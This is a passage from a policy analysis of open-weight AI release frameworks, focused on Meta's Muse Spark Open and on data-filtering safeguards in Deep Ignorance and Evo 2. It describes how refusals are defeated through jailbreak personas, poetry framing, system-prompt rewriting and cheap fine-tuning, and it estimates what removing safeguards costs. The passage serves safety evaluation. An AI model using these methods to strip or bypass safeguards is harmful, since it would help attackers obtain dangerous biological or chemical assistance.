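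*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a curve to the best scores of retrained open-weight models at each level of original training compute, then checks how the curve moves from one period to the next. An upward shift suggests that better training methods are adding ability without more initial compute. Some of the shift may come from newer base models, so it doesn't directly measure how much old weights gain.

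Past gains might still overstate future ones. Reasoning training was an unusually large advance, and a safety margin wide enough for another like it would block many harmless releases. But a developer that expects only small gains should give evidence for that, because people can apply any new method to the published model for as long as it is in use.

### How frameworks set the margin

Anthropic's 2023 policy had an explicit safety margin. According to Davidson and colleagues, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks. Outsiders can check rules like these, but Anthropic wrote them for models it would host and could test again. Davidson and colleagues think a developer needs less of a "safety buffer" if it can monitor how people use the model and block risky enhancements, which implies that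 a developer that publishes weights needs more of one.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, bases safety margins on how uncertain the evaluators are. It presumes that a model has reached the dangerous level in biology if it scores about as well on biological tests as certain hosted models whose developers had taken precautions, such as Claude Opus 4. Unless the developer has better evidence to the contrary, it would not publish the weights. METR offers the document as an example and not necessarily as its ideal, but the presumption is a sensible way to handle a result that nobody can interpret confidently.

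Meta's sensitive trigger for harder cyber tests leaves some room for error, but Meta tests models only with current tools and scaffolding and makes no explicit allowance for later ones. Under its April 2026 framework, Meta also presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after "non-material" fine-tuning or new scaffolding, even if the change increases a dangerous capability. This is workable for a hosted model, because Meta controls the changes and can reassess the model if a change turns out to be larger than expected. With open weights, other people make the changes and need not tell Meta. These changes may also add up as each developer starts from the last one's improved version.

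*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* finds a related gap in frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The frameworks already call for testing with strong scaffolding, but the companies reassess models mainly after training events, such as a finished training run, and treat gains from scaffolding as an open problem. A developer of open-weight models should also retest its old releases when a major new technique appears. The results would come too late to withdraw the weights, but the developer could use them to warn defenders and correct the margin for the next model.

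### Whether a fixed model becomes less dangerous

The release rule is based on a fixed threshold, but defences also improve after publication. Software companies fix the flaws that an old model can exploit, and defenders get better AI tools. Meta describes cyber defence as "not static" and promises to keep building tools that help major systems withstand more capable attackers. In the example above, suppose that better defences raise the danger level from 75 to 85 while later methods raise the model's score from 60 to 80. The model would then be above the old danger level but still below the new one.

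Qwen2.5 made its large gain within about four months. If an attacker can improve a model that quickly and defenders need two years to catch up, the model will be dangerous for most of those two years. The argument from better defences is therefore more convincing for flaws in widely used software, which companies can sometimes fix in days, than for biological weapons, where a vaccine or better building ventilation could take years.

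Rival models also improve, so an attacker may soon have a better model than one published today. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024, higher than any of the retrained versions of Qwen2.5, and it was available for download, so anyone who wanted the best open model for mathematics could have used it instead.

But better rivals can also make old weights more capable, because people can train the old model on the rivals' answers. DeepSeek did this with R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and a Qwen2.5 model about one-twentieth the size. This training, called distillation, gave the Qwen model much of R1's mathematical ability, and far more people could run it. A developer that expects its model to become obsolete should therefore ask whether even attackers with modest hardware will have a better alternative.

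OpenAI defines its "High" level for biology by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so new rival models do not raise that threshold. A developer could still allow for better defences, but it should say which ones it expects, when they will be in place, and how much they would reduce the harm. Until it has evidence that the defences will arrive before the later gains, it should leave the threshold at 75.

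## Whether removable safeguards should count: Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

A developer can compare a model's risk with its release threshold before or after counting safeguards, and the results may differ. In April 2026, Meta rated Muse Spark, its main AI model, as likely "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. In October, it published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open, after giving it extra safety training. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove such training, so a framework has to specify how much the training counts when assessing the model against the threshold.

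### From a hosted model to a published one

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the model as people used it in the Meta AI assistant, with no API access. Meta gave the "high" rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios.

The most direct evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta built with Faculty, an outside contractor, around the steps most likely to stop a real attacker. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and Meta labelled a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average. Meta ran the same tasks on three unnamed open-weight models. The table shows how many tasks each model reached that level on, excluding tasks that Model C refused.

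| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Obtaining, producing and releasing biological agents | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

It is hard to tell from these scores how dangerous the models are in practice. The models had no internet access or other tools, so Meta calls the results a lower bound. The experts also disagreed about which answers would actually help an attacker.

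Meta then took several safeguards into account, including training the system to refuse dangerous requests, detecting and deterring persistent misuse, and monitoring users' behaviour over long periods. It keeps the full list private because disclosure could weaken the protection. With these safeguards in place, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

That rating applied only to the hosted product. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It also put off a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help a well-resourced group develop a new kind of biological weapon until a later deployment called for it. In May, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the model unsuitable for open release. When Meta assessed a variant in June, tests without safeguards again could not rule out "high" risk, and the company relied on the same safeguards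 to reduce it, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*.

On 15 October, Meta published a newer model, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2, so the April rating does not automatically apply to it. Meta said it had given the model "additional safety post-training" because open weights raise their own concerns, and reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that the company kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, and that Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

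Meta did not disclose in its announcement how it rated Muse Spark Open before safeguards, whether it carried out worst-case fine-tuning, or which safeguards it counted towards the decision. It leaves these details to its model card and forthcoming evaluation report. In April, Meta committed to training a model in dangerous subjects before any open release, so skipping this fine-tuning would mean it had not followed its own framework.

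If the April rating is a fair guide to the newer version, Meta could have reached an acceptable rating in at least three ways:

- The published model may be worse at chemistry and biology than its predecessor.
- Meta may have counted the extra safety training as reducing the risk.
- The threshold may have changed when Meta renamed its framework.

Under the April rules, at least, Meta could not simply have argued that similar open models already existed. Those rules cover outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's model does not count as an existing tool. The extra safety training is the only change that Meta links to the open release, so the second explanation is the most natural one, but the announcement does not confirm it.

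### Meta's pass mark for refusals

In its April framework, Meta gives an example of the evidence it would accept for a hazardous model. The example uses BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts from SecureBio about dangerous pathogens, toxins and research methods. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks to get around its refusals.

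Muse Spark did much better in Meta's tests, where the Meta AI assistant refused 98.0% of the BioTIER prompts, compared with 21.2% for Kimi K2.5 and 13.3% for DeepSeek-R1, two open-weight models. The assistant still refused more than 92% under each of five attacks. One attack gave the model a persona without rules, one put the request inside an encyclopedia article, one turned it into poetry, and two added strings that researchers had optimised to defeat refusals in other models.

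The 40% mark is low for a safeguard that has to work alone. A model could pass while answering six in ten dangerous questions from someone who pastes in a well-known jailbreak. But on a hosted service, refusals are one layer of protection among several. Before launching Muse Spark, Meta also hired outside testers who found a handful of working attacks, and it blocked most of them in the assistant, which it could not do for downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open.

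Meta's framework lets the company raise the marks when a model's abilities or form of deployment increase the risk, but it gives no separate figures for open weights. The October announcement does not mention either mark, so it is unclear whether Meta applied them to Muse Spark Open.

Another problem is that Meta measured the 98% on the whole product as users would meet it, including standing instructions and system-level protections that do not come with the weights. These layers can make a large difference. In one test of harmless cybersecurity tasks, the model alone wrongly refused 4.3%, while the assistant in its slower "thinking" mode refused 27.2%. The difference was small in another test, where attackers seeking help with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% against the assistant. Muse Spark's weights alone might therefore not score 98% on BioTIER.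 A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should measure refusals on the files it will publish.

### A refusal rate when users can remove the refusals

A simple formula shows how much a refusal rate is worth once people can strip out the training behind it:

*R* = *C*[(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) + *p*]

Here *C* is the risk with no safeguard, *r* is the refusal rate, *p* is the probability that the user removes the safeguard, and *R* is the remaining risk. The user leaves the safeguard in place with probability 1 − *p*, in which case only a fraction 1 − *r* of the risk remains, and removes it with probability *p*, in which case the model refuses nothing.

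The table gives *R* as a share of *C*. The first row uses Meta's 80% mark and the second uses Muse Spark's score.

| Refusal rate | Nobody strips it (*p* = 0) | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.5 | Everyone strips it (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |

If nobody can remove the safeguard, improving it from 98% to 99.9% cuts the risk by a factor of 20. If *p* is 0.5, the same improvement reduces the risk only from 0.51*C* to 0.50*C*. Additional ordinary safety training therefore reduces the risk from a published model only slightly, even when it produces an impressive score. Making the safeguard harder to remove would reduce the risk much more.

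The value of *p* should describe the people who could do serious harm, and they have the strongest reason to remove a model's safety training. Basing it on ordinary users can make it too low, because most people who download a model have no interest in weapons and may never touch its safety training. If 1% of downloaders strip the safeguard and those people account for half of the possible harm, *p* should be 0.5.

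The formula is also crude because it treats a refusal as final, although a user can rephrase the question. If a model refuses 98% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. On a hosted service, 50 suspicious requests might get the user banned, but nobody sees them on a private machine. But a weapons project needs many correct answers, so a single answer may not help much. Fine-tuning in a dangerous subject could also push the true risk above the *C* the developer measured.

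Removing a safeguard may not require training. To run its 44 attack tasks, Meta used a helpful-only version of Muse Spark, but this version still refused some requests because of safety data that Meta could not fully remove. For this version and the three open models, the testers rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to describe a new safety policy permitting chemical and biological topics. Refusals fell to a manageable level without any apparent loss of quality, although Model C still refused many of the tasks. Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls its system prompt and could attempt the same attack. The test does not show that it would work on Muse Spark Open, which has had more safety training, but the attack takes little effort and Meta should have tried it.

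Meta also makes retraining easier. On the day the weights came out, PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning the model, including by reinforcement learning. Offering this is reasonable, but OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with the same kind of training, so Meta has little basis for treating retraining as an unusual attack.

The April framework requires Meta to test its safeguards against such retraining. Taken literally, this means fine-tuning the model to comply and then running BioTIER again. If the model then refused as rarely as the retrained gpt-oss, it would not meet even the 40% mark. If Muse Spark Open kept refusing after a serious attempt to retrain it, that would be an important advance on the defences Casper and colleagues reviewed. Meta does not claim such an advance in its announcement.

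### Counting nothing that a downloader can remove

The strictest position is to set *p* at 1 and judge a published model as though it had no refusal training. The argument for this is that a person willing to spend months making a weapon will not give up because a chatbot declines to help, and that only one person has to remove the refusal training and share the result. A developer that sets *p* too low also cannot correct the mistake after publishing the weights.

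The rule is also easy to check. The developer removes the safeguards, gets the model to perform as well as it can, and compares the result with the threshold. Under this rule, Meta could not have published the version of Muse Spark it assessed in April, because it had rated that version "high" without safeguards.

One objection is that developers will stop doing safety training if it doesn't improve a model's risk rating. A framework can fairly easily prevent this by requiring refusal training in every release without counting it toward the rating.

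Opponents can more reasonably reply that the rule exaggerates the risk. Some dangerous people are impulsive or badly organised, and a refusal will stop a few of them. The true value of *p* is therefore below 1, and the true risk is below *C*. A developer that ignores the difference will sometimes withhold a model it should have published.

That is correct, but the difference is probably too small to change many decisions. At *p* = 0.5, even perfect refusals only halve the risk. To justify publishing at half of *C* but not at *C*, a developer would need to know *C* to within a factor of two. Meta's tests are far less precise than that, since its experts could not agree on which scores would matter in the real world. A safety margin that covers this uncertainty would cancel most of the credit for refusals.

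### Counting refusals only against unskilled users

A developer could instead count removable safeguards in some threat scenarios but not others. Meta already separates its chemical and biological scenarios by skill. In some, small cells with low or moderate skill try to make known weapons, and in others, well-resourced experts try to produce something more harmful.

Refusals look more useful against the first group. Its members gain the most from a model's help because they know the least, and people who cannot follow a laboratory procedure may also be unable to retrain a model with 816 billion parameters. If so, the developer would use a low *p* for the unskilled scenario and set it at 1 for the skilled one. This is more realistic than assuming that everyone who wants to misuse a model can retrain it.

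However, biology and computing are different skills. A programmer who has never worked in a laboratory is a novice in Meta's scenario but could still retrain a model, and a group needs only one such member.

Unskilled users can also rely on other people's work. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* offers a converted copy of Muse Spark Open with instructions for running it at home, using one command to install the software and another to start the model. Nothing suggests that Unsloth removed any safeguards, but someone who did could distribute the result in the same way, and a novice would find it just as easy to run. The remaining obstacle would be hardware, since Meta recommends two high-end Apple desktop computers, which many people cannot afford but a small group could.

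A novice may not need a copy of Muse Spark Open with its safeguards removed. If the model refuses, they can use another open model. Kimi K2.5 scored lower than Muse Spark on SecureBio's virology test (41.6% against 49.7%), but it refused far fewer of the BioTIER prompts.

Refusals therefore protect against unskilled users, but mostly only until a good copy of the model without them becomes easy to find. For a popular model, that probably won't take long, so the model has to be safe enough without refusals on the day of release. The exception is a danger that will also pass quickly, such as a set of software flaws that companies are about to fix. That exception doesn't apply to Muse Spark, whose "high" rating was for chemical and biological weapons.

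### Counting safeguards by what they cost to remove

Supporters of a third position would give each safeguard credit in proportion to how hard it is to remove. They can point out that if enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues hold, a rule that excludes removable safeguards may exclude all of them. Such a rule would treat a model whose safeguards can be removed in an afternoon the same as one whose safeguards take a year and several million dollars to remove, so developers would have no reason to pay for the stronger protection.

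In the formula, *p* would then depend on cost, as the share of the danger that comes from people able and willing to pay it. Meta's April framework leaves room for this approach, since it allows the company to consider money, computing power and access to laboratories when judging whether an attacker could succeed.

Ordinary refusal training would earn little credit on Muse Spark Open because, by a rough estimate, an attacker could remove it cheaply. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, so an attacker would need at least 21 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold them. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small number of added parameters and need little more memory than that. Renting 32 chips for a day at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1,500. Skilled work and failed attempts would add to this, but the total would still be trivial for a serious group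 and affordable for a determined hobbyist.

The main objection is that one attacker can pay to remove a safeguard and others can then use the resulting model. Suppose that removal costs $100,000 and that a thousand people would like to misuse the model, none of whom has the money. The safeguard stops all of them until one wealthier group removes it and posts the modified model online, where any of them can use it. A developer that compares the removal cost with a typical attacker's budget will therefore overestimate how much protection the safeguard provides.

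A framework can give substantial credit to obstacles that each group of attackers must overcome for itself, such as buying laboratory equipment, obtaining restricted materials and finding computers to run a very large model. Sharing a file does not reduce these obstacles. Refusals are different because one person can remove them for everybody. For obstacles that only have to be overcome once, the relevant budget is that of the richest group likely to share its work, including people who strip models for fun or on principle and have no interest in weapons.

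Later methods can also make safeguards easier to remove, and a half-hearted test by the developer will make removal look harder than it is. So the credit given to safeguards should be based on the easiest attack that anyone, including outside testers, has found, with an allowance for better attacks later.

With those limits, the third position seems best. It gives refusal training almost no credit in a decision to publish, much like the strict rule. But a developer can still earn credit by showing that a safeguard is hard to remove, for example because the model never learned the dangerous material. The developer would have to provide the evidence, and a refusal rate measured on the unmodified model would not be enough.

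Meta could supply that evidence in its full evaluation report for Muse Spark Open by fine-tuning the published weights with budgets of, say, $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million, and reporting the BioTIER refusal rate and the scores on the 44 attack tasks after each attempt. If refusals collapse at the smallest budget and the fine-tuned model does as well on the tasks as Muse Spark did in April, Meta should rate Muse Spark Open "high" for open release, however well it refuses before fine-tuning.

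## Safeguards meant to survive modification: Deep Ignorance and Evo 2

A downloader can cheaply train away a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. If the model never learned that material, the downloader has to teach it, which takes data as well as computing. Some developers have tried to create a durable safeguard by leaving the material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, tested this in language models. The developers of Evo 2, a publicly released model that works with DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Both filters made the models worse at the dangerous subject, but undoing much of the effect takes only about $100 of computing.

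### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models shared a design and a training length, and differed mainly in whether text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, had been filtered out of their training data. Few researchers can afford to train whole models for such a comparison, but it shows the effect of filtering much more clearly.

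The filter has two stages:

1. **Keyword search.** The researchers had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document containing fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 92% of documents passed this way, at very little cost.
2. **Classifier.** A small AI model reads the remaining documents and judges whether each one really covers a dangerous topic or only mentions ordinary biology.

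The classifier used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. In their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of those in the main phase of training. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they also discarded many harmless documents.

Deep Ignorance measures the effect of filtering using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four choices. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better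 than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge, though. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, only a few points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. Their results show that filtering can work, but not how much dangerous knowledge a frontier model would still have after the same filtering.

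### How much retraining the filter withstood

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

Harmless fine-tuning produced an even clearer contrast. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from training on ordinary encyclopedia text, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. This matters for open-weight models because most people who modify a model mean no harm, and filtering at least prevents them from restoring dangerous knowledge by accident.

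Ten thousand steps is still not much, since the attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand.

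Deep Ignorance treats the cost of data as a more promising barrier. WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, and the paper suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, plus considerable expert effort, on a good training set. The WMDP figure includes test questions in more than one subject, so it overstates the cost of the biology text. But hazardous material may be harder to collect than WMDP's harmless substitutes. Nobody has measured how the effort put into a dataset affects how well training on it undoes the filtering. A dataset is also as easy to share as a modified model, so only the first attacker has to pay for it.

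Filtering can also be defeated without retraining, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, because they could still understand and use facts they had not learned. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, so the two methods work better together than alone. But no combination withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text.

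The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the subject. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### What later studies found about Evo 2

Evo 2's developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). They excluded such data as the genomes of pathogenic human viruses to ensure that an open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The exclusion seemed to work at first. When people prompted Evo 2 for the missing viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

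Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on genomes of harmful human viruses. They then tested it on a prediction task relevant to misuse, using a virus that was in neither the original training data nor the retraining data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.59. The original model did no better than guessing, and a specialised tool scored 0.8.

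This is at most a partial recovery. The retrained model also became slightly better at predicting unseen viral genomes, but its advantage over a control version retrained on viruses that infect bacteria was not statistically significant. Black and colleagues may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because limited computing power forced them to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read from a million units to about 4,000.

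*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* provides stronger evidence that the exclusion was weak. Retraining on some excluded viruses quickly improved the model on closely related species still missing from its training data, though the improvement carried over poorly to more distant relatives. About 29 chip-hours of retraining raised the average correlation between Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results from 0.03 to 0.16, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had excluded nothing.

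The same study found that Evo 2's internal representations already contained some useful information about the excluded viruses before any retraining, presumably learned from the rest of its data. The model's answers had therefore understated how much information it contained. A developer that tests only a filtered model's answers will overestimate how well the filter worked. The researchers add that a correlation of 0.16 is modest and that their findings do not show Evo 2 to be a real-world threat.

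Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure how much the exclusion had reduced the model's abilities. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison with ESM-2, a protein model, by training filtered and unfiltered versions at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The filter was therefore selective, but retraining the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its performance for less than $80.

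The effect of filtering also varied widely between viruses. In the largest filtered model, one viral family accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost ability to model viral proteins. On the mutation test, the filter made almost no difference for some other families. A developer could therefore report a large average loss even if filtering had little effect for the viruses that concern it most.

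| Safeguard | Model | What undoing it took |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering text on dual-use biology | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | About 10 chip-hours for a full attack, plus the data |
| Excluding eukaryotic viruses | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 29 chip-hours to come close to an unfiltered model on one task |
| Excluding viral proteins | ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 12 to 20 chip-hours |

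The figures come from slightly different chips and very different tasks, but none is out of reach for a serious group. The main difference is that most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so an attacker avoids the difficulty of gathering data that O'Brien and colleagues hope will protect a language model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filters slow or deter adversaries but do not block them, and notes that undoing a filter has historically taken time and skill. AI agents that can set up and run a training job would reduce both.

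### Whether filters work better in larger models

Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than the ones in these experiments, so it matters how results change with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this by training language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

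Token filtering removes individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. If a history article contains one sentence on treating a disease, a token filter can remove that sentence and keep the rest, whereas a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown in training. They ask how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model to the same level on medical text:

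slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing needed for an equally good unfiltered model

At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering produced a slowdown of about 7,000 times, meaning that the filtered model had as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30 times. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods. Refusal training also worked better on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones, although the researchers had worried that a model that lacked medical knowledge would be hard to train to refuse medical questions.

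The slowdown measures how little a model knows, not how hard it is to train the missing knowledge into it. Rathi and Radford found token filtering only about ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. That is useful, but those removal methods fail so quickly that overcoming a tenfold improvement may still take little compute.

Undoing a filter seems to take more computing as models get larger. In the ESM-2 experiments, the computing needed rose by 9 to 16 times between the 150-million- and 650-million-parameter models, and by 3 to 6 times between 650 million and 3 billion, with each model a little over four times as large as the last. If the computing needed rises in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a model 100 times larger than the biggest ESM-2 would cost around $8,000. If it rises with the square of the size, the cost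 would be around $800,000. The measurements fall between these two patterns, but extrapolating them to a much larger model of a different kind is mostly guesswork. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each version only once, so some of the apparent trend could be chance.

In one large model, gpt-oss, OpenAI's partial filtering of biology text seems to have made little difference. Casper and colleagues take this to mean that how well filtering works depends on how a developer does it. They may be right, but nobody has yet published a clear success at the scale of a frontier open-weight model.

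### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to block access to dangerous knowledge that a finished model already has. Tamper-resistant training usually simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method for building safeguards meant to survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The paper tested TAR against its own demanding set of attacks and presented it as the first method to withstand them.

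O'Brien and colleagues report worse results from two independent teams, who found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison, partly for this reason and partly because it is expensive and delicate to run.

The same thing has happened to other defences. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best defences have survived several hundred steps in independent attacks. Some of this gap may be due to the different units, since 300 steps with 16 examples each is 4,800 examples. But the pattern is too consistent for units to explain all of it. Defences that do withstand several rounds of fine-tuning also tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

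More recent work has not closed the gap. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested newer defences against well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning, and attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences had focused on stopping a model from learning harmful behaviour, but much of the harmful knowledge was already in the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explores training against stronger simulated attacks. Casper and colleagues also suggest training against a greater variety of attacks, and perhaps applying these methods during the original training. They acknowledge that training applied afterwards may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply.

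Until that changes, filtering is the best-supported durable safeguard, with circuit breaking as a possible addition. Much of the evidence for filtering comes from one group, and *Deep Ignorance* shares five authors with the survey by Casper and colleagues. The less favourable ESM-2 study comes partly from the same UK institute, which makes its result more persuasive.

### Whether a model can reason its way back

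A capable model might deduce information that its developer filtered out of its training data. Thinking Machines, which hopes to use filtering, raises this possibility and calls the method an open research question. It is optimistic because it believes much of biology consists of specific findings, such as the conditions under which an experiment works, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily deduce.

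This seems right for facts that depend on experiments. A model cannot deduce a measurement that someone had to make in a laboratory, although good general knowledge may be able to help it narrow down the possibilities. It is much less convincing for cybersecurity, because a model that understands how software works can look for flaws in it by reasoning, and a developer could not remove that understanding without ruining the model for programmers. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security among the unsolved problems.

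The ESM-2 experiments give some idea of how far permitted data can make up for missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed only 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so the filtered one stayed behind. Removing viral data therefore still mattered, but a developer cannot assume that a model will stay as weak as it was at release.

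Both studies of scale found that filters had more effect as models grew, which is evidence against the simplest worry, that larger models would be better at filling such gaps. But protein models do not reason in words, and Rathi and Radford's language models were far too small to solve hard problems step by step. The retrained versions of Qwen2.5 showed that reasoning training can make published models much more capable within months, but nobody has published a test of how such training affects a large filtered model. Casper and colleagues add that models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data, and that no theory reliably predicts when they will.

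Search tools make the problem harder. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model offers limited help if it has to look up dangerous information, since the person could look it up without the model. That holds for someone who can understand what they find. But a novice may download a technical paper and still not know which parts matter or why an experiment failed, and a model that reasons well could explain both.

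Ignorance might still make the model worse at research. Human experts search their own field more effectively than outsiders do, and the same could be true of AI. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A developer could run one by giving a filtered and an unfiltered reasoning model the same search tools and realistic tasks. If the filtered model did nearly as well, filtering would provide little protection when search tools are available, even if the model did badly without them.

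Current evidence suggests that filtering will hold reasonably well against a model's own reasoning when the danger depends on specific facts that are unpublished or hard to find. A framework should not rely on it when the facts are easy to look up, or when the dangerous skill is an application of a general one.

### What evidence would let a framework count such a safeguard

A framework can account for durable safeguards by measuring the model's capability after an attacker has tried to undo them, then comparing that score with the release threshold. An effective filter will lower the score, so the framework does not need a separate discount for it. The reliability of this test depends on how good the attack was.

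The developer first has to state the attacker's budget for computing, data and expert time. Take a model with a threshold of 75, an allowance of 10 points for later gains, and these invented scores:

| Attack budget | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Filtered model plus allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| $100 | 78 | 45 | 55 |
| $10,000 | 80 | 62 | 72 |
| $1 million | 82 | 79 | 89 |

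The developer could publish the filtered model if it only had to withstand attacks costing up to $10,000, but not if it had to withstand a million-dollar attack. If the developer chose the budget after seeing the scores, it could pick one that allowed publication. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. None of the filters in the experiments above would protect against such an attacker unless the data proved impossible to get. Money and skilled working hours are better units for a budget than steps and tokens because they are easier to compare across models. The cost of a step or token depends on the size of the model and the length of each example.

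A second team, preferably one that gains nothing if the safeguard holds, should then repeat the attack. This has to happen before publication. The developers of a defence know which attacks they designed it for but may not think of the ones that break it, as with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues made such checks easier by releasing their models and filtering code while keeping the filtered-out documents private. A company could give outside testers the same materials under a confidentiality agreement.

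The tests also need to cover several kinds of attack. Fine-tuning has received most of the attention, but O'Brien and colleagues found a weakness by putting text in the prompt, and Kuo, Smith and Yadav found others without any retraining. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against the full range of changes people can make to a model. At a minimum, a developer of a filtered language model should test it with fine-tuning, with relevant documents supplied, and with both together, because the combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

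Black and colleagues propose "rule-out" evaluations for biological models, which would aim to show that a harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Most current tests can only confirm that a danger exists. A rule-out test has to be sensitive enough that a dangerous model would rarely pass it, and a test of written answers alone would not have been sensitive enough for Evo 2. Black and colleagues also warn that an average score may be the wrong measure, because an attacker may need only one success among many attempts.

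The last piece of evidence is what the same capability would cost elsewhere. After a release, an attacker will take the cheaper of two routes:

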